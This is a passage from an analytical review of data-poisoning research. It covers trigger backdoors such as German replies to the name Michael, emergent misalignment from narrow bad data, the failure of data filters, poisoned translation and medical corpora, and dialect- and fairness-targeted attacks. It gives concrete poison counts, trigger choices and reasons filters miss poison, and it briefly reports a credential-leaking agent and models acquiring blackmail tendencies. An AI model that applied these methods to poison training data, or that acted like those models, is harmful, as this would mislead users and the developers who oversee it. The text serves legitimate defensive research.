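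The formula also explains the rise and fall at a fixed total. The trigger never appears in training if all the examples are clean, and nothing distinguishes it from the task if all are poisoned. The formula predicts a peak at a 50% poison share when $q = 1$ and at a lower share when the clean examples match less well.

Measurements of the models' internal activations support this account. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the activations shifted slightly towards German for every name. For Michael, the shift was about 14% as large as the shift caused by an instruction to speak German. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, the shift for Michael was about 82% as large.

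However, the formula fails in other cases. Without clean data, $L$ stays near 0.03 however many poisoned examples there are. But Gemma learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone, with peak rates averaging 26% for 50,000 lists and 100% for 200,000. The formula also predicts that more data of both kinds strengthens the backdoor. But in another experiment, where a misaligned model wrote the number lists, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists produced a 70% rate of misaligned answers, while 150,000 of each produced only 26%. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration and did not fit them to the results, so the formula can't predict how often a given model will show the trait.

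### The minimum number of poisoned lists

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 clean lists and varied the number of poisoned lists. When there were too few poisoned lists, the attack failed even with 100,000 clean ones.

| Poisoned lists | German replies to Michael at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

The formula imposes a ceiling of $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is low when there are few poisoned examples. But with the constants above, $L$ is 0.21 for 400 lists and 0.25 for 500, which hardly suggests such a sharp threshold. The batch size seems to matter too. With 500 poisoned lists, none of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced any German replies, while all three runs with batches of 256 did. At a batch size of about 200, the average batch would contain one poisoned list.

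Adding more clean data to these 500 poisoned lists eventually weakened the backdoor, which is consistent with the dilution argument. Peak rates were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, however, the backdoor persisted with up to 400,000 clean lists. At that size, an average batch contained only about half a poisoned list, so one poisoned example per batch is not strictly required.

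These results come from two small language models and one tiny image classifier, with poison that the researchers constructed. Most of the language-model runs used the same trigger name and trained with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, Gemma also learned to reply to Michael in German, but later lost the behaviour in six of nine runs. It never learned the behaviour with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method. The researchers did not test pretraining, where the effect could go either way because a web-scale corpus might contain a lot of matching clean text but would also spread the poison very thinly over the batches.

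### More varied clean data

Unrelated clean data usually did no harm in these experiments and sometimes reduced the poison's effect. In the bird experiment, adding general instructions kept the persona rate at or below 0.5%, compared with 8.1% with poison alone. In the reward-hacking experiment, the share of misaligned answers stayed at 6.0% with mathematics problems but rose to 9.7% with general instructions from Alpaca, a common dataset. The poisoned examples in that experiment were short everyday tasks, which are more similar to Alpaca's instructions than to mathematics problems.

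In one set of runs, Clarke and colleagues came close to testing whether more varied clean data protects a model. They combined 10,000 poisoned lists with 20,000 clean examples and replaced a growing share of the clean number lists with Alpaca instructions.

| Clean number lists | Instructions | German replies, answers mostly by Qwen3-8B | German replies, answers mostly from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
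| 20,000 | 0 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 28.4% | 10.4% |
| 3,333 | 16,667 | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor is weaker with the mixed sets, which are more diverse than the uniform one, but they also contain fewer lists that match the poison, which could account for much of the drop. To isolate the effect of diversity, the team would have had to fix the number of matching lists and vary only the rest of the data. The backdoor's strength also depended on who wrote the answers, but the experiment doesn't show why.

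Clean data gave clearer protection when the poison had no trigger. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. When the poisoned examples included a trigger, the same instructions kept the model's answers normal when the trigger was absent, but 49% to 54% were misaligned when it was present. Pallakonda and colleagues likewise found that clean data kept the credential-leaking agent's backdoor conditional on the date.

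Nobody has shown that more diverse training data is safer in general. Diverse clean data can help a model behave normally on ordinary inputs, but the poison may then cause harm only when its trigger appears, and ordinary tests don't include the trigger. A broad corpus is also more likely to contain examples that match the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, and these can help the attacker. Diversity may still help in other ways, such as reducing accidental errors that affect only one kind of text.

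### More varied harmful examples

Evidence on the diversity of the poison comes mostly from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They also trained models on fewer unique examples, as few as 500, repeating them to keep the number of training steps the same. These models were less misaligned.

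This suggests that many different bad examples do more harm than a few repeated ones. In an extreme case, Lin and colleagues taught a backdoor with 200 identical copies of one request, and even a close paraphrase didn't activate it. But the number of unique examples is an imperfect measure of diversity, because a random 500 of the 6,000 programming answers probably include most of the kinds of flaw in the full set.

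Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that far fewer examples can be enough to cause misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples (295) had slightly more effect than the full set, even without repetition. The two studies used different models and kinds of bad example, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the second shows that misalignment doesn't always increase with the number of unique examples.

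The choice of training examples made a large difference. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by checking whether training on it would change the weights in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. They then tested the estimates by retraining the model on different selections of examples.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | About 45% |
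| Without the most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Only the most influential 5% | Up to 60% |
| Only the least influential 5% | About 20% |

Removing a fifth of the bad advice could make the model worse. The less influential examples were harmful on their own, but in the full set they seem to have weakened the effect of the others. An example's influence also depended on the model, so rankings from one model family worked less well on another.

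In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of choosing which images to poison in the training data of image classifiers, poisoning the same number with each method. Choosing images that represented the whole range of clean images gave an average attack success rate of 96.3% across six settings, 4.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative in each setting. A defender therefore can't assume that poison will form a conspicuous cluster. It is unknown whether this result holds for text.

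Harm also depends on how closely a user's request resembles the harmful examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 prompts. They measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts nearer the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt.

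By this reasoning, harmful examples on many subjects should affect more kinds of request than examples on one subject. But distance from the training data is only part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. It fell even when they turned code into advice, which should have brought the training data closer to the test questions.

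### Inspecting data one piece at a time

Suppose a developer buys the 5,000 number lists from the German experiment and checks them before use. Someone reading the lists would find only numbers, and a model fine-tuned on them alone would answer in English, even if a test prompt mentioned Michael. The lists could still create a backdoor once the developer mixed them with their own clean lists. A better test would train a model on the combined data, but it would still miss the backdoor if none of the test prompts mentioned Michael.

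A test can also miss harmful data. A model trained only on a batch of bad financial advice becomes misaligned, but the same batch could appear harmless if it is tested in a mix with thousands of ordinary instructions.

Removing suspicious examples is also difficult. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (Engels and Nanda, June 2026), an informal Google DeepMind research update on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), examines unwanted traits that nobody had planted on purpose. These included date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and a tendency to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test.

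A pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model acquired both traits when fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It mostly did not acquire them when fine-tuned on the same prompts with their original answers, which came from other models, so the answers were the main cause.

The pair then looked for the examples responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers on those prompts and Olmo's everywhere else was enough to produce the trait, and using Olmo's on those prompts and Gemini's everywhere else removed it. But when they deleted the selected prompts and kept Gemini's answers on the rest, the trait remained almost unchanged.

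Engels and Nanda discuss seven hypotheses for why filtering fails. Among them, the remaining examples might contain mild versions of the trait that a filter can't detect, or they might suggest a general character that includes the trait. The training data also might not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Their results count against subliminal learning as the cause, because it normally requires both models to start from the same weights, and these two started from different weights. The results don't show which of the other explanations is right.

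The difference between deleting and replacing a bad answer resembles the earlier example with chargers. Deleting it leaves the model without guidance for that kind of prompt, while replacing it with a good answer directly contradicts the bad behaviour. Keeping the original prompt should also matter for a backdoor, because a good answer to a prompt that contains the trigger contradicts the backdoor, whereas a good answer to a similar prompt without the trigger can strengthen it. This point about backdoors is an inference from the two sets of experiments, since Engels and Nanda's data had no planted trigger.

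In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee obtained similar results with a different model. They ranked 25,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. Only about 0.2% of the examples mentioned valid feelings or concerns, but such language remained just as common in the model's answers after filtering. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned the behaviours before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act consistently as an assistant.

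Filtering worked in two cases. The first was the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. The second was a test with a known source of harm, where the data consisted of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A language model that read each example found 97.3% of the bad advice, and removing the examples it flagged cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. Inspecting examples one at a time can therefore work when each bad example is recognisable and the behaviour comes mainly from those examples. The German number lists meet neither condition, because they look harmless and their effect depends on the clean lists around them.

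Clarke and colleagues point out that such combinations could arise by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger, while the outputs of the others provide the clean contrast. The team suggests removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. They have not tested this as a defence, though German replies disappeared when they removed the names from the number lists. A developer would need to know which features to remove, and a subject area is much harder to remove than a name.

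## Languages, topics and social groups with little data

A large corpus can still contain little data for a particular language, topic or social group. Suppose the shop now has 100,000 reviews, 2,000 of them in a regional dialect, and an attacker flips the labels on 200 of the dialect reviews. The poisoned reviews make up 0.2% of the whole set but 10% of the dialect reviews. If accuracy on dialect reviews falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points, because the dialect makes up 2% of the reviews.

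The table shows what the same 200 flipped labels amount to in groups of different sizes.

| Reviews in the group | Poison share, whole set | Poison share, group | Overall drop if the group loses 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.6 points |
| 500 | 0.2% | 40% | 0.15 points |

The same amount of poisoned data makes up a larger share of a smaller group's data, and the damage is harder to see in the average accuracy. If the shop tests its classifier on 1,000 reviews, the overall accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so a drop of 0.6 points could not be distinguished from chance. Only about 20 of those reviews would be in the dialect, and an accuracy of 90% measured on 20 reviews has a standard error of almost seven points. The shop would need more dialect reviews to detect anything smaller than a very large drop.

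The poison's share of a group's data should matter little for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because clean data doesn't contradict it. But if the attacker uses a dialect, language or topic as the trigger, every clean example from that group contains the trigger and contradicts the poison. Adding clean text from the group should then dilute the attack, but adding text from elsewhere should not.

### Poison in a small language pair

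Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained a single model to translate between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. Of the 98.78 million sentence pairs in the training data, 54 million were Indonesian–English and 430,000 were Malay–Javanese. The team put 1,024 poisoned pairs into the Malay–Javanese data to teach the model mistranslations, such as "Dopey Einstein" for "Einstein". They checked whether the same mistranslations appeared when the model translated Indonesian into English.

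The paper's headline result is a success rate of about 20% in the large language pair from poisoning less than 0.01% of the data in the small one. The 1,024 poisoned sentence pairs are about 0.001% of the whole corpus but 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese data, so the "less than 0.01%" figure is correct only for the whole corpus.

The team tried three kinds of poisoned pair. The table gives their results for models trained from scratch. The BLEU score measures translation quality by overlap with a reference translation (higher is better).

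| Poisoned pairs | Success, Malay to Javanese | Success, Indonesian to English | Quality, Malay to Javanese | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Words inserted into unrelated sentences | 17.7% | 13.8% | 16.1 | 20.7 |
| A word replaced in a fitting sentence | 39.8% | 13.3% | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| Indonesian–English sentences filed as Malay–Javanese | 27.4% | 19.9% | 11.2 | 20.6 |

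The 20% figure comes from the last row, where the poisoned sentences were in Indonesian and English and only their language tags were wrong. Poison that was mostly in Malay and Javanese still transferred between languages, but reached only 13% to 14%. In the last row, Malay-to-Javanese quality also fell by 30% while average quality did not change, which shows that an average can hide damage to one group.

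Adding more poisoned pairs strengthened the backdoor in Malay–Javanese but had little effect on the other language pairs, apart from Indonesian–Javanese. The choice of trigger mattered more. With 4,096 poisoned pairs, the attack from Indonesian to English succeeded 19.3% of the time when the trigger was a noun that exists in both Malay and Indonesian, and 32.0% when the noun exists only in Indonesian. The team attributes this to the corpus containing more correct translations of the shared nouns, which compete with the poison. This can't be the whole explanation, because a nonsense word, which has no correct translations, reached only 10.2%.

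Developers of multilingual models also increase small languages' exposure to poison when they repeat those languages' data to help the model learn them. This repeats the errors in the data too. Wang, Xu and colleagues used temperature sampling, which in its usual form draws from a language pair with $D$ sentences in proportion to $D^{1/T}$, and set $T$ to 1.5. Indonesian–English is 126 times as large as Malay–Javanese, but the model would see it only about 25 times as often. Each Malay–Javanese sentence, poisoned or clean, would therefore come up about five times as often as each Indonesian–English one.

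The transfer failed when the languages did not share a script. The team poisoned Tamil–Javanese data, using Tamil words as triggers. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time from Tamil to Javanese and about 62% of the time from Tamil to English or Indonesian, but never from English to Indonesian. The model had linked the mistranslation to the written form of the Tamil word, and an English word with the same meaning did not trigger the mistranslation.

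### One trigger in six languages

A shared script does not guarantee that a backdoor transfers between languages either. In *Char-mander 2 Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three multilingual models to rate the toxicity of text in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They poisoned one language at a time so that the word "Google" changed the rating, then inserted the same word into sentences in all six languages. These are some of the results with 4.2% of the data poisoned.

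| Model | Poisoned language | Success in that language | Highest success in another language | Success in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya (8 billion parameters) | English | 54.0% | 1.6% (German) | 0.6% |
| Aya | Portuguese | 97.8% | 1.0% (German) | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | English | 94.6% | 68.2% (Portuguese) | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Portuguese | 99.8% | 92.8% (German) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Italian | 71.0% | 0.8% (Portuguese) | 0.4% |
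| Gemma (7 billion) | Spanish | 99.4% | 78.0% (Portuguese) | 0.2% |
| Gemma | German | 98.4% | 1.2% (English) | 0.2% |

The backdoor hardly ever spread between languages in Aya, but it often did in the other two models. Transfer could be much stronger in one direction than the other. In Llama, poison in Portuguese affected 92.8% of German inputs, while poison in German affected 8.6% of Portuguese inputs. The backdoor almost never spread into or out of Hindi in any model.

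Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer between languages depends on the model's architecture and on how much of each language was in its pretraining data, and that script matters little. As evidence, they report that a trigger's success rates in Latin letters and in Hindi's script were within 1% of each other. But Hindi is the only one of the six languages with a different script, and it also belongs to a different branch of the language family and probably had less pretraining text. Six languages are too few to separate these causes. They did not test low-resource languages.

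The poison share within the affected language was probably much higher than 4.2%. The team tested shares of 2.5%, 3.3% and 4.2%, which would equal 15%, 20% and 25% of one language if all six languages had equal amounts of data. If so, about a quarter of the poisoned language was corrupted in the runs above, which would explain why accuracy on clean text suffered. In Aya and Llama, it fell by 8 to 23 points in the poisoned language and changed little in the others. When the team poisoned Hindi in Aya, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 62.1% in Hindi but by less than four points on average across the six languages, and a test in English alone would have missed almost all of the damage.

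### False medical claims in pretraining text

Topics, like languages, can have little training data. In a *Nature Medicine* study, summarised by the US health agency AHRQ in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues put false medical information into the Pile, a widely used pretraining corpus. Their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, or about 500 tokens per article.

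TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers from models whose training data was 0.001% poison contained incorrect information, and that poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the team had not targeted. The 7% figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model. The 4.8% increase is measured against such a model, but neither account makes clear whether it is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 10% of the unpoisoned model's answers were harmful, a relative increase would bring the share to 10.5%, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 14.8%.

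Poisoned tokens must have made up far more than 0.001% of the text about vaccines. If the corpus had contained ten million tokens about vaccines, for example, one million false tokens would have been about a tenth of the training text on the subject.

NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. One likely reason is that a benchmark covers a whole field. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and the model gets five more of them wrong, its score falls by only half a percentage point. Another likely reason is that a model may pick the right answer from a list but still repeat a false claim when it writes freely.

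Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as many tokens, so the estimate assumes that the share has to stay the same. Souly and colleagues found that simple backdoors don't require a constant share. For a topic, though, the assumption is reasonable, because a larger corpus also contains a larger amount of accurate text about vaccines. Graf and colleagues' experiments on preferences between companies also support the assumption, since a fixed share had a roughly stable effect. A direct test would keep the 2,000 articles and enlarge the rest of the corpus.

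The NYU team also built a system that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. The system doesn't depend on finding a few false articles in a huge corpus. However, it needs a reliable database, which exists for medicine but not for many other subjects with little data.

### Measures of unequal harm

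Studies of fairness compare a model's behaviour on different groups. For a classifier that flags abusive comments, let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the classifier flags a comment, $Y=1$ that the comment really is abusive, and $A$ the group. Two common measures are

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)\right|,$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1)\right|.$$

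The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier flags their comments, and the equal opportunity gap is the difference in the share of real abuse it catches.

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 200 of each group's comments are abusive. It catches 180 abusive comments in both groups, but wrongly flags 40 harmless comments from the majority and 120 from the minority. The demographic parity gap is 30% − 22% = 8 points. The equal opportunity gap is zero, even though the minority's harmless comments are three times as likely to be flagged (15% against 5%). Overall accuracy is 90%. A study that reports only one measure can miss the harm, and the gap in the rate of wrongly flagged comments is often the most useful figure for the people affected.

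For models that write text, researchers can instead send the same request in two dialects and compare the toxicity of the answers.

### Poison written in a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as the trigger. Each poisoned example paired a request in AAVE with a toxic answer built on one of ten racial stereotypes. They mixed these examples with clean ones from Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned four models with LoRA. One series of experiments used roughly 4,000 clean examples with 4, 40 or 200 poisoned ones, and the other used 15,000 clean examples with 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones.

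An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of the models' answers to AAVE requests and to the same requests in standard American English. Both series included runs with 200 poisoned examples, which allows a comparison of the same poison count in a smaller and a larger set. Each cell gives the toxicity score for AAVE, then for standard English.

| Model | No poison | 200 poisoned, about 4,000 clean | 200 poisoned, 15,000 clean |
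|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.6 / 0.3 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 66.1 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 5.3 / 0.8 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 2.4 / 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 1.0 / 0.7 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 24.1 / 1.9 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 1.0 / 0.4 | 14.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

With more clean data, toxicity in standard English was lower in all four models, though only barely in Qwen, while toxicity in AAVE was higher in three of the four. This would be expected if the clean examples are almost all in standard English, so that the 200 poisoned examples, though 1.3% of the larger set, made up nearly all of its AAVE. The clean examples would then teach the model to avoid toxicity in standard English and leave AAVE as the cue for it, much as clean number lists sharpened the German backdoor in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

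The results are too erratic to establish this. In the larger set, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 16.6 for AAVE with 50 poisoned examples, 1.5 with 100 and 2.4 with 200. That set also has no matching run without poison. Whether larger models are more vulnerable, as Abbas and colleagues conclude, depends on which runs one compares. The larger Llama model was more toxic than the smaller one with 4,000 clean examples but far less toxic with 15,000.

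An October 2025 revision of the study adds a Southern dialect. Abbas and colleagues report that poisoning raised toxicity and stereotyping for dialect inputs, most consistently for AAVE, and that standard English scored lower but was "not immune". In the first version, they had called standard English largely unaffected. The revised wording fits the table better, since the smaller Llama model's score in standard English rose from 0.3 to 11.5.

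The team also used GPT-4o to check the answers to AAVE requests for stereotypes, because a polite answer can still be demeaning. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o flagged stereotypes in 72% of answers at the 5% poison share. For Qwen, it flagged them in 34% of answers with four poisoned examples and 42% with 200, although the toxicity scores were close to those of the unpoisoned model. Abbas and colleagues take this as evidence that toxicity scores miss much of the bias. But the Qwen figures hardly change with fifty times as much poison, and the published stereotype results for Qwen include no unpoisoned model. Some of the stereotypes may have been present before poisoning, or GPT-4o may have flagged stereotypes where there were none.

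### Classifiers of abusive language

In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that detect abuse. They added a trigger to harmless comments linked to a minority group and relabelled those comments as abusive. They used one dataset of 16,672 online comments, grouped by race, and another of 6,883 tweets, grouped by gender. They tested ordinary BERT, HateBERT (a version pretrained on abusive text) and a BERT classifier trained to treat groups equally. The table gives each figure before and after the attack, averaged over five runs, with the gaps in percentage points.

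| Data and classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, BERT | 73.6% to 65.2% | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Comments, HateBERT | 75.9% to 66.0% | 1.7 to 2.5 | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| Comments, debiased BERT | 72.7% to 64.9% | 1.1 to 10.3 | 1.5 to 11.9 |
| Tweets, BERT | 89.0% to 83.8% | 6.6 to 8.3 | 11.5 to 19.5 |
| Tweets, HateBERT | 89.6% to 83.9% | 7.3 to 12.7 | 12.9 to 15.5 |
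| Tweets, debiased BERT | 87.3% to 75.2% | 10.8 to 19.2 | 10.1 to 16.5 |

The gaps widened in every case, but accuracy also fell by 5 to 12 points. A developer with a trusted test set would notice a drop of that size, although Liang and colleagues call the attack hard to detect.

Most of the damage to the two ordinary comment classifiers seems to have affected both groups about equally. If BERT had lost its 8.4 points of accuracy only by wrongly flagging the minority's harmless comments, the demographic parity gap should have grown by about that much or more, but it grew by half a point. BERT was also a poor classifier before the attack, about as accurate as calling every comment harmless, which would score 72.6% because 27.4% of the comments are abusive.

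The debiased classifier's results look much more like those of a targeted attack. Its demographic parity gap on comments grew from 1.1 to 10.3 points. Training for equal treatment did not protect this classifier, perhaps because that training relies on the same corrupted labels.

In a separate comparison, poisoning the minority's harmless comments led to a demographic parity gap of 11.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for poisoning the majority's. This doesn't show that small groups are easier to harm, because flagging more of the majority's comments can offset an existing bias against the minority, which shrinks the gap even though it does damage.

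*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) describes a better-hidden attack, in which the classifier is accurate and fair on ordinary inputs and discriminates only when a trigger is present. The paper reports an average attack success rate above 85% for the targeted groups, with "minimal accuracy loss". Earlier attacks on fairness often reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Xue and colleagues report that an attack that flipped labels at random within the target group succeeded only about 26% of the time, even with a poison share of 50%.

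| | FABLE | BadFair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Falls by 5 to 12 points | Falls very little |
| Gap between groups on ordinary inputs | Widens by 0.5 to 9 points (demographic parity) | Stays small |
| Gap between groups on inputs with the trigger | Not the aim of the attack | Large |

The trigger in an ordinary backdoor changes a classifier's output whichever social group the text is about. Xue and colleagues found that this remained true even when they poisoned only the target group's examples. In one test, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of the target group's inputs and on most of the other group's. The attack discriminated between the groups only once the training set also contained correctly labelled examples from the other group with the same trigger. Those examples reduced success on the target group to 79.5%, though optimising the trigger recovered some of the loss.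 A fairness audit that used only text without the trigger would not detect this discrimination, however much text from the target group it included.

### Scarce data or an attacker's aim

Random labeling errors can harm a group with little data far more than other groups, even if no one targets it. If 30% of labels in every group are wrong at random, a majority vote over five similar examples is wrong about 16% of the time, but a majority vote over 51 is almost never wrong.

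Datasets are often assembled less carefully where data is scarce. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 audit of multilingual web datasets that found no usable text in some low-resource languages. Few people can check text in these languages, and the automatic tools for checking it are also weaker.

Models also treat groups differently before any poisoning. Coggins et al. (2025), in *That Ain't Right*, asked several models equivalent questions in standard English and in African American and West African varieties, and found a notable drop in accuracy for one of the varieties. But the gap depends on the measure. *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, an informal study from December 2025, found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had nearly identical alignment scores for African American Vernacular English and standard English.

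An attacker who targets a group adds a second kind of harm, which would also occur in a large group if the attacker had enough poisoned examples. To separate the two kinds of harm, researchers would have to vary the amount of clean data from the group while holding fixed either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the group's data. None of the poisoning studies described here does this.

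- Wang, Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs. Their two poisoned language pairs differ in size (430,000 and 70,000 sentences), but also in script and trigger words.
- Beniwal and colleagues varied the poison share, the trigger and the language.
- Abbas and colleagues varied the total amount of clean data, but added no clean AAVE.
- Liang and colleagues varied the poison share among the target group's harmless comments from 10% to 100%, with the group's size unchanged.

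It is plausible, but untested, that the same share of poison within a group does more damage when the group is small. When Tänzer and colleagues cut the number of clean examples in one category, BERT failed to learn it, but their experiment used no poison. Plant and colleagues poisoned Basque data but did not vary how much there was.

### The cost of filtering out non-standard language

Filters that defend against poisoning can also remove the clean text that a small group needs. Loss-based filters discard rare clean examples along with poisoned ones, and quality filters for pretraining text similarly discard text containing dialect, slang or old spellings.

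In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) compared how much non-standard language different Basque sources contain. The largest standard corpus has 1.22 billion words, mostly from news sites, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. They collected another 188 million words from social media and 21 million from books written between the 16th century and 1975, many of them in dialect. An automatic classifier labelled about 0.1% of the sentences in an average Wikipedia article as non-standard, compared with 14% for social media accounts and 73% for the old books. The new material makes up about 15% of the combined text.

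They pretrained BERT-like models on the standard corpus, on the new one and on both. Models trained on both did better on tasks with social media posts, dialects and historical texts, and no worse on tasks in standard Basque. The gain was larger when there was little fine-tuning data. Every model still did worse on non-standard text than on standard text. Smaller models did best when they specialised in one kind of Basque, so the benefit of mixing also depends on model size.

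Part of the improvement may come from the combined corpus being larger than the standard one. The experiment also tested ordinary performance, not poisoning. But non-standard pretraining text could let a model learn a dialect from fewer fine-tuning examples, which could both reduce the harm from mislabelled examples and help the model learn a backdoor tied to the dialect.

Filtering can also raise the poison share. In the Malay–Javanese experiment, Wang, Xu and colleagues discarded the fifth of the data that a language-identification tool scored lowest. One kind of poison was cleaner than much of the real data, so 99.85% of its pairs survived and their share rose by about a quarter. The effect would be stronger if a filter gave low scores to the group's own way of writing. Suppose a quality filter removes half of the shop's 1,800 clean dialect reviews but only a fifth of the 200 poisoned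 ones. That leaves 900 clean and 160 poisoned reviews, which raises the poison share in the dialect from 10% to 15%. Across all 100,000 reviews, the filter would still appear to have worked, since it removed 40 poisoned reviews and less than 1% of the clean ones.

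## Robustness to unfamiliar inputs and the loss of refusals

Average accuracy on a familiar test set can hide damage that affects only a small group or appears only on other kinds of input. Researchers use "robustness" for two things that such a test set can miss: staying accurate when inputs contain typing errors or come from a new source, and keeping trained safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, after further training.

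If the shop trains its classifier on charger reviews and tests it on other charger reviews, a score of 92% is a poor guide to its accuracy on kettle reviews or on reviews typed in a hurry. Suppose the shop also fine-tunes a chatbot on 1,000 customer questions and tests it on 200 more. The chatbot could go from answering 1% of harmful requests to 40% without any change in its score, because no customer in the test asked for anything harmful.

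### What pretraining adds

Early evidence that pretraining limits the harm from wrong labels comes from image classification. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained classifiers on 50,000 small photographs and replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones, in steps of ten points. Averaged over these levels, the error on a ten-category task was 28.7% for a model trained from scratch and 15.9% for a pretrained one. On a 100-category task, the error fell from 55.4% to 39.1% with pretraining. The benefit remained when they removed categories related to the ten-category task from the pretraining data, so it did not depend on the model having seen similar objects.

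However, the pretrained models made only 10 passes over the corrupted data, at a low learning rate, while the others made 100. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the shorter training that pretraining makes possible, which reduces memorisation of wrong labels. The training set also stayed the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining helps more when data is scarce.

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the source of the text inputs but not the labels. In one experiment, they trained models on long film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested them on short reviews by critics.

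| Model | Accuracy on viewers' reviews | Accuracy on critics' reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| Convolutional network | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% |

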